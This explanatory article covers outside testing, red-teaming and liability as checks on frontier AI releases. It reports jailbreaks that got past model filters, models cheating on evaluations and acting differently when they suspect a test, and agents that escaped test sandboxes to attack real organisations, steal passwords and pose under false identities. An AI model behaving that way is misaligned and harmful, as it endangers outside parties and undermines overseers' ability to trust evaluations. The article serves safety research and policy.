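# Independent testing, red-teaming and legal liability as checks on advanced AI before release

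## What are outside testing, red-teaming and liability?

Outside testing, red-teaming and legal liability are three checks on a company's decision to release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Release means making the model available to users outside the company. In outside testing, a body other than the developer measures what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections work. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways to make the system fail. Liability is the duty to pay for harm, which a court can enforce after the harm has happened.

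Checks are wanted because developers have a conflict of interest. The company that trained a model knows more about it than anyone else, but it also earns money from releasing it and does not bear all the harm if the release goes wrong. If a model helps an intruder shut down a hospital's computers, for example, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. The company therefore has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in favor of release. This can happen even when it acts in good faith, for instance if a test result is ambiguous two days before a launch.

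The industry accepts a version of this. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says that in-house teams know their systems deeply and that outsiders bring independence and fresh methods. It adds that outside work cannot replace a company's own safety processes. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, makes the point about conflicts of interest more directly. It also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend are notoriously hard to build.

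### What each check does

Outside testing measures what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had Mythos 5 attack simulated computer networks and measured how far it got. It completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In a similar network with basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine, it got no further than step 21 of 23. Such results can be compared with those of other models tested under the same conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of how an attack on a real company would go, because no one was actively defending the simulated networks.

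A red team searches for ways to get past a model's protections. The same institute, UK AISI, also attacked Fable 5, the same model with extra filters. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak, a way around the protections, that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computer systems. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack with software tools. A working jailbreak proves that the protections can fail, but a week without finding one is only weak evidence that they hold. UK AISI warned against treating the hours it had spent as a measure of how strong the filters were.

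Testing and red-teaming overlap. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes expert red-teaming as one of several evaluation methods, and a success rate over a fixed list of attacks is as much a measurement as any other test result. The important difference is whether the tester chose the questions beforehand or follows whatever looks promising. The second approach goes deeper but covers less. The institute notes, for example, that its red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

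Liability measures nothing. It works through expectation, since a company that foresees paying for harm has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

| Check | Question asked | When it acts | Who acts | What it produces | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | How much can the model do, and how does it behave under set conditions? | Mostly shortly before release, sometimes earlier or later | Government institutes, nonprofits, specialist firms | Scores, and comparisons with people or other models | Abilities the tester failed to draw out; behaviour that changes under test |
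| Red-teaming | Can anyone make it fail, and how? | Before release, and often long after it | Company staff, hired experts, bounty hunters, attack programs | Working attacks, or a record of failed ones | Attacks nobody tried |
| Liability | Who pays for the harm? | Beforehand through expectation, formally after harm | Injured people, state lawyers, courts | A reason to take care; compensation | Harm that nobody can trace to the developer, or that it cannot afford |

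Models that behave differently when tested are a current problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's November 2026 models said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and the company concedes that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use.

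Four related practices are easy to confuse with these checks. Internal testing uses many of the same exercises, but the developer's own staff run them. Most testing is internal; Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in-house. An audit examines whether a developer's claims, records and practices meet a stated standard, and the auditor may never use the model. A licence is government permission that a company must have before release, whereas a bad test result can block release only if a law or contract gives it that effect. Monitoring tracks the model's behaviour in use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for example, it added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside users have the model working with tools (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

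Only some outside assessors act as a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes those who confirm a developer's results, or test the same safety claim by other methods, from those who supply expertise or extra staff. For example, a developer with no virologist on staff might hire one, who may improve the testing a good deal without checking any of the developer's claims.

### One model from training to release

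Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with an unusually long system card of more than 300 pages. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine a model's output. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, with some of the filters removed, to a small number of trusted partners.

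Anthropic first trained the model on web text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. The company saved snapshots during training and prepared a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want such a version because refusals hide what a model can do. For example, a model that declines to discuss a virus may still contain detailed information about it.

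Anthropic then measured the model against its safety framework, the company's published rules for measuring severe risks and deciding what to do about them. The Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks as typically having two stages. The developer first checks whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds protections and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Here, outside groups contributed tests to the first stage. UK AISI tested the model on its simulated networks, and METR, a research nonprofit, tested whether the model could automate AI research. METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's view that it could not yet do so.

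The most telling test was a biology exercise that Anthropic ran with the outside group Frontier Design. Six biologists each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on a plan to protect rice crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the six teams included a plant-disease specialist, and two of the other three outperformed all of them. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might cross its higher biological threshold, the point at which a model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. But six teams are a small sample, and protecting crops is only a proxy for developing a weapon, so the decision was left to the judgement of people at the company. They decided that the model fell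 short of the threshold, and described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic then added safeguards, measures to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Fable 5 has two layers of safeguards against hacking requests. A detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the safeguards to catch some legitimate work too. Its head of product management calls the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

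Red-teaming is mainly done at this point. Anthropic reports thousands of hours of it before launch, by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff. The largest effort by number of attempts was a public contest with the firm Gray Swan, with about 100,000 attempts against very similar filters on Opus 4.8. Participants found two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. In a private contest against Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

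Those figures somewhat overstate the filters' strength. Anthropic acknowledges that contestants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block. Its own attack program could rewind, but still completed only 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Another outside team, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 despite the new filters, and needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version. Together with UK AISI's quick success with single questions, these results fit Anthropic's description of the filters as very hard but still possible to break.

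The company made the release decision. A Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic has the final say on how a new model changes the company's published risk analysis, and outside findings contribute to the launch decision. UK AISI was still attacking the safeguards on launch day.

Liability has no date on this timeline because no court examined Fable 5 before its release or was required to. The law could have influenced the release only if the people who decided how long to test, how strict to make the filters and what to write down were thinking about a future lawsuit. That influence is almost impossible to observe from outside the company, so liability is much harder to evaluate than a contest with 100,000 entries.

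Not all releases follow this order. A model can be dangerous before release because staff use it in their own work, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. Red-teaming can also continue indefinitely after release. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in its earlier GPT-5.6, and planned to continue automated red-teaming while the public used the model. A developer may also decide against general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

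A developer can skip outside testing altogether, because it gives testers access voluntarily and can withdraw that access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Two months later, according to Help Net Security, the institute returned to test the next version alongside METR and Frontier Design.

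### From voluntary promises to a vetoed law

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team major new models internally and externally for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and report the results publicly. Most of them already ran red-team exercises in-house, but KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* described the agreement by all seven to let outside experts test their systems before public release as new. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. PBS's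 *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

A year later California's lawmakers tried to write duties of this kind into law. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, or using it in-house for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. The developer would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and to hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable.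 From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, but the bill did not require anyone outside the company to test the model. The state's Attorney General could have sued for damages, and for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how rigorously it had investigated and documented the risks, so either side could have used the test records as evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after intense lobbying by the tech industry (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a threshold based on cost and size could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public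 a false sense of security, and that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### The case for using all three

The argument for combining the checks, as SB 1047 partly did, is that each supplies something the others lack. Tests can show that a model is capable enough to need strong safeguards, and red teams can show where those safeguards break, but neither obliges a company to act on the findings. Liability gives the company a reason to act, because it may have to pay for harm, but it still needs testers and red teams to find out where that harm might come from.

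This is a claim about how companies, testers and courts will behave, and it could be wrong. A developer might avoid tests whose results a plaintiff could later use in court. A clean report might become a legal defense, which would weaken the incentive for care that liability was supposed to create. Testers who need the developer's permission to see the next model might soften their report on the current one. If such effects are common, the three checks together could achieve less than one good check alone.

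## What does an outside test involve, and what can it show?

An outside test begins with a particular harm and a guess about how an AI model could help cause it. Testers call this a threat model. The worry that AI might get out of control is too vague to test, so testers need one specific enough to suggest tasks, such as the worry that a model could do most of an AI company's research, so that its systems improve faster than its staff can check them. To test for this, a tester can give the model research problems and compare its work with that of human researchers.

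METR, the nonprofit that tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic, also tries to anticipate the risks of stronger models. When it assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it first checked whether the model fitted the trend of earlier ones. It then extended that trend by six months and asked whether a model with the predicted abilities could carry out either of the two threats METR was considering. This makes sense because a company may be using a stronger model in-house well before anyone outside tests it.

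### The steps of a test

Once the tester has a threat model, it agrees with the developer on which version of the model it will get, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and what it may publish. The tester then tries to get the model to show the most it can do, a process called elicitation. A model's score depends heavily on its instructions, its tools, the number of attempts it gets and the software around it (the "harness") that lets it run commands and see the results. A model tested in a poorly designed harness can look much weaker than it does when a skilled person uses it.

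A success in a test is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a simulated network even once, without cheating, it has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of time, had a tool crash, or recognised the test and held back. A failure is good evidence of inability only if the tester has tried roughly what a determined user would try.

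The tester then runs the tasks and needs something to compare the scores with. METR uses human working time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method is to estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, and then to fit a logistic curve for each model that predicts its chance of success. Such a curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the expert's time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon is easy to misread as the time for which a model can work alone. It describes the difficulty of the task, and a model might finish a "two-hour" task in minutes.

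The estimate is precise only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had already expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and, as METR (2026) reported in January, increased the number that take an expert eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Hard tasks are expensive to make. The head of one testing company, EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

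Interpretation can matter more than the measurement. In June 2026 METR ran its tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) published three results:

| How METR counted attempts at cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
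|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each choice is defensible. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether a model could have done it without cheating, and finding the hidden answer takes some skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion was probably right, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers, which an outside test is supposed to check.

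Cheating occurs across models and testers. UK AISI found in July 2026 that every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, mentions the difficulty of measurement in its full title.

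The last step is to report the results. Most reach the public as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, sometimes with a longer account on the tester's site. The developer usually reviews the text first, if only to protect trade secrets.

### Capability, help, behaviour and evidence

METR's time horizon comes from capability tasks, which measure what a model can do at its best. They are the most common outside tests and the easiest to repeat. But as Lee points out, benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to mark, while much real work involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. A high score shows real skill but may overstate what the model could do in a job.

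Testing whether a model makes a person more dangerous requires human participants. The tester randomly assigns volunteers with little training to work with or without the model on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Both groups can use the internet, so the difference in their success rates estimates what the model adds beyond it. If 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the model has raised the success rate by an estimated 20 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points.

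A trial like that can show how much a model helps people in practice, which a capability task can't. A model may contain all the right information but be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. It may also add little to what a search engine offers. But recruiting volunteers and watching them work for days or weeks is hard to fit in before a launch. Anthropic's rice-fungus exercise with Frontier Design saved some time by asking graders to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, but this replaced a measurement with an opinion. It also involved trained biologists, so it gives little information about novices.

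Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell such a scenario from real use. Sabotage in a test like this reveals a real problem, but testers can generalise from good behaviour only by assuming that other situations are similar to the scenarios in the ways that affect what the model does.

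An outsider can also check the developer's evidence without running the model. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models posed little risk of sabotage, and METR reviewed it. METR (2025) saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's sabotage report and a revised version in March, and promised a further review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. Such a review can catch a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but it is much less likely to reveal that the company left evidence out or that nobody collected it.

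### What each level of access adds

Most disputes about the value of an outside test concern access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access, but doesn't define it concretely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to do so in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

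| Access | What it adds | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | A test of the product as customers get it; filters and usage limits can hide what the model can do | Below AL1 |
| Filters switched off | Results that separate blocking software has not affected | AL1 |
| Version without refusal training | A way to tell "won't" from "can't" | AL1 |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs of cheating, refusal or holding back | AL1 |
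| Further training by the tester; probabilities of each answer | Abilities that prompting misses; more precise scores | AL2 |
| The model's internal activity, with freer retraining | Hidden behaviour that may never appear in the output | AL3 |
| Internal documents | A check on the developer's claims | From bare assertions at AL1 to full reports and transcripts at AL3 |

Deeper access helps, for example, by letting a tester read the model's probabilities. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. A tester who asks it ten times will usually see between one and five right answers, so the estimate could easily be 10% or 50%. A tester who can read the probability directly gets 30% without repeating the question. This works best for short answers. A task with hundreds of steps has too many possible paths to add up their probabilities, so the tester still has to run it repeatedly.

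A tester who briefly trains a model further on examples of a dangerous task may also bring out an ability that no prompt had revealed. This gives a better idea of the upper limit of what the model can do, which is especially relevant if customers will be able to retrain it themselves.

A developer can grant AL3 without handing over the weights, either by letting testers inspect the model's internal activity through a controlled interface or by having them work on site. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside testers had used such methods on models with public weights but not on closed ones. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies.

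They match AL1, which they treat as the minimum, to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. They admit that others could read the Code differently. They also think companies can manage the main objections to deeper access, which are leaks and the demands on their own staff, with audit methods used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and document rooms. I would worry more than they do about one of their examples, in which a malicious tester could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that never refuses requests.

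One kind of access can't simply replace another. A tester with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of documents, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find by questioning the model, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

### METR's test of GPT-5, 2025

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the most thorough outside tests of its time. METR (2025) later called it a big step forward in assessing whether a new or near-future model could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The evaluation took three weeks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

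The main measurement was the time horizon on software tasks. A post in a forum thread started by tdko gives it as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. This was a clear improvement, in line with the trend. A model that fails half of all two-hour tasks is far from able to replace a research team, so the result left a comfortable safety margin, at least for threats that depend on long stretches of skilled software work.

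The number is less certain than it looks. The same post says that GPT-5 could have reached 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures. Lee, writing in April 2026, puts the figure at about 3 hours, probably because METR had recalculated its estimates with the larger set of tasks. None of these figures would have changed the conclusion in 2025, but they show how much a result can change when the model stays the same.

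METR also had to take some things on trust. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI attested to METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR some assurance, but it could not inspect those results itself. In 2026 METR ran a broader exercise inside four companies. It reported that the deeper access let it estimate an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed (METR, 2026).

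### METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, 2026

A year after GPT-5, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September 2026. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR (2026) had 10 working days of access through an API (an interface for programs) and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

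METR called the evaluation preliminary. It was not meant to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies. It also did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developers intend. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

In the system card, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from able to replace the company's research staff and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Anthropic described the outside findings as consistent with these conclusions.

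About six weeks later METR published a different kind of study, based on analysis of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times and that METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

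The two results could both be right, because Anthropic's measure counted only the speed-up due to AI, while METR's figure of two included every cause. But they addressed nearly the same question, and the 11-week study using a company's records produced a much more alarming answer than the 10-day test of its model. Five tasks can show how good a model is at research problems, but not how much faster a company of several thousand people works because it has the model. That depends on how staff use it, how many copies they run and what slows them down. Anthropic redacted parts of the longer study too, so METR could not publish its more detailed estimates.

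### Testing windows and early versions

Under the EU Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Nearly all known testing windows are shorter. Most of the windows listed below come from miclchen's compilation, which an AI model assembled and a person spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
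| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
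| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The length of tests shows no steady trend, and the sample is skewed because many companies and testers never disclose how long a test took. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days for testing instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing.

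A short testing window mostly affects the quality of elicitation. In one to three weeks, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems, but Charnock and colleagues argue that they usually can't design new tests, adapt their tools to the model or repeat a failed run. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran into this limit with Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected suitable experiments to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was probably more informative than a hurried assessment would have been.

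Longer windows also have a drawback, because developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch. A tester who starts a month early gets an early version, known as a checkpoint. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The released model may have learned more, may refuse different requests, or may come with different filters. A few more weeks of training are unlikely to take a model from poor to excellent at programming, but they could easily change how it responds to a suspicious request. Results about behaviour and safeguards therefore probably carry over to the released model less well than results about broad ability.

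A sensible compromise would be to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat a small part of it on the final one. The tester would need access to the final version before launch, as METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another answer is to stop tying tests to releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than a test of one model at launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, goes further and argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would do harm during training or internal testing. A test just before release is still useful against misuse by customers, because that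 danger begins at release.

### When a test reaches real systems

Testing can itself cause harm, as became clear in July 2026. The largest incident happened during OpenAI's own testing. On 8 July the company began a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of models that work through a task with software tools. Some of them got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, counted about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Hugging Face reported that the only customer assets the agents accessed there were solutions to the challenges they were supposed to solve.

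Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything. OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, in which its models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, according to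 Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

UK AISI's incident happened because it had deliberately turned off the developers' filters and left internet access on, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to win over the maintainer, who refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and the institute noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

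These accidents are partly a result of good elicitation. Switching off filters and supplying realistic tools shows a model's abilities more accurately, but it also removes protections that would limit the damage if something went wrong. Better isolation would have prevented several of the incidents, but it would have made the tests somewhat less realistic.

They also revealed behaviour that planned tests had missed. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the faulty set-up, because the models had apparently believed that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after a closer study, which also found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When it built a simulated version of the worst case,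 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because, before acting, the models correctly said that the environment was a simulation.

Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against use for hacking. UK AISI is adding live monitoring and will require a specific justification for internet access. Both changes are reasonable, but they make outside tests slower and more expensive to set up, and small testers with a week of access will find it hardest to comply.

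## What can a red team find that a standard test misses?

A standard test uses cases chosen beforehand, while a red team changes its attacks as it learns, so the two can give very different impressions of the same protections. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company sent 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts to a Claude model with and without new filters, which are separate AI models that check the model's inputs and outputs. The filters reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a model protected by filters of this kind. Within a week, one team had found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight of the company's forbidden questions about chemical weapons.

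Both results are correct. The 4.4% is an average over a list, and an attacker can ignore everything on the list that fails. If every attempt had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures, which improves their chances, but a good filter may stop every variation on the same idea. Getting one answer to one question is also much less than finding a universal jailbreak. Even so, a low average success rate gives little assurance against someone who can keep trying.

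A fixed test is better than a red team for estimating what ordinary users will encounter. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses these rewritten replies to forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy. A red team can't produce such an estimate because its members pick unusual conversations on purpose.

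### From threat model to retest

According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI companies borrowed it from them.

A red-team exercise, like an outside test, starts with a threat model. OpenAI's hacking threat model for GPT-5.6 covers three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. OpenAI expects serious help with hacking to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It therefore cares most about universal jailbreaks, since an attacker who needed a new trick for every exchange would soon find the work impractical. A red team that follows this threat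 model will treat a single harmful answer as a minor finding.

The organisers then set the rules, most importantly what counts as a success. In a bounty programme that Anthropic ran before its public challenge, participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two standards for judging the answers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on the same filters. One required answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's, and the other required about the same detail. Testers count more failures under a looser standard, but some of them are less serious.

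A red team's results also depend on its skill, time and access. OpenAI let UK AISI and four private teams read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors GPT-5.6's conversations, and immediately showed them how the filters had labelled each attempt. Real attackers don't get this information. For earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI also gave UK AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, and switched off other protections so that the team could attack one layer at a time. This access makes each hour of testing more productive, but makes it hard to estimate how many hours an outsider would need.

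After the search, someone has to confirm that an apparent success is real. One participant in Anthropic's bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault. The filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A test of the filter alone would probably have missed this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, treats attacking whole systems, not just the models inside them, as central to red-teaming.

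A jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task, which would reduce the danger. OpenAI checked for this with the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so an attacker using the jailbreak would have had a model almost as capable.

The last step is to repair the safeguards and test them again. With the safeguards on, that jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks before OpenAI's repairs and on none afterward. Developers don't always leave time for an independent retest. In spring 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

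Old attacks can then become a fixed test for the next model. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds on GPT-6 Astra, along with new automated attacks. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is solid evidence that the newer model resists the kinds of attack OpenAI already knows about.

### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

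In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, sponsored by UK AISI and several developers. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts over a month, competing for $171,800 in prizes.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and something the agent must not do, such as showing one patient another patient's medical records. They hid the models' names from the attackers. AI graders judged each attempt immediately, and experts from UK AISI were available for appeals.

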